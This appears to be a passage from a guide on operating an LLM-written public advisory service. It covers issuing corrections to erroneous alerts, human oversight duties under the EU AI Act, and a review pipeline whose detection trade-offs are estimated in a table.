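In the earlier example, a laboratory's new nitrate code left five notices an hour without a warning they needed. After three days, about 360 of them would have gone out. Staff should search the stored source records for the new code, because the notices don't mention nitrate. They should start with notices that people may still be following.

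The correction should go to the people who received the original advisory, through the same channels, and begin with what they should do differently: "Do not use boiled tap water for baby formula. This corrects our notice of 2 pm Tuesday." CAP, the alert format described earlier, has separate message types for updates and cancellations, and a field that links them to the original alert.

ShakeAlert's false warning shows the difference between removing an error and correcting it. Information about the earthquake disappeared from USGS sites within moments, but the cancellation came roughly an hour after the alert, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. A person who has taken cover needs a message, and may never see that a web page has changed. USGS did post a notice on the page saying that the event had not occurred and that it had deleted the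 data (The Washington Times, 2025), which is better than leaving the page blank.

A service can't control every copy of its advisories. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that during Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post by the National Hurricane Center into English and turned "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness". The service can still check how its advisories appear on the main platforms and include those copies in a correction.

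### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

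Neither article requires a person to read every output, so sampling and targeted review could be enough. Three reviewers who can correct individual advisories but can't halt the service probably wouldn't be enough.

Whether an advisory service counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. The Act's list includes safety components in the management of water supply and systems that dispatch emergency services, but it doesn't name public warnings. AI in many medical devices also qualifies. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its duties for high-risk systems to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A service should confirm which date is in force for its type of system.

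### The 600-an-hour service from start to finish

With these parts together, each advisory goes through the following steps:

1. A program checks that every feed has supplied current data. If one hasn't, the service uses a template or holds the advisory.
2. The LLM writes the text. The program inserts the approved warnings whose conditions hold, and checks the required fields.
3. The detector looks for missing critical facts.
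4. Flagged routine advisories wait for a reviewer. Flagged urgent ones go out, as a verified core if possible, and a reviewer reads them next.
5. Reviewers spend their remaining time on random unflagged advisories, and each result updates the CUSUM score.

Without the warnings inserted in step 2, six advisories an hour lack a critical fact. The pipeline flags 1.5 of them, and the random reviews find another 0.14. Even if reviewers miss nothing, about 4.4 an hour, or 105 a day, go undetected. The table compares ways to reduce that number. An omission counts as caught even if it is corrected after an urgent release.

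| Change | Escaped per hour, perfect reviewers | Escaped per hour, reviewers who find half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Three more reviewers | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Detector finds 50% of omissions, with no more false alarms | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Program inserts half of the missing facts | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Better detector and inserted facts | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Doubling the staff would help least, because the extra reviewers would read randomly chosen advisories, nearly all of which are complete. A detector twice as good would help much more, but only if reviewers act on its flags. Even if the detector found all six omissions an hour, three would remain if reviewers missed half of them.

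Inserting the facts helps most because it doesn't depend on the detector or the reviewers. But the assumption that a program could test for half of the omitted facts is plausible only for services whose source records are mostly structured data. A program can test a nitrate reading or a road closure, but it can't reliably tell which remark in a 580-sentence hospital record should have reached the summary. The service can estimate its own share by counting how many of the omissions found in its random audit had a condition that a program could have tested. If the share is one in ten, inserting those facts would leave about 4.7 escapes an hour with reviewers who find half, and the better detector would be the wiser investment.
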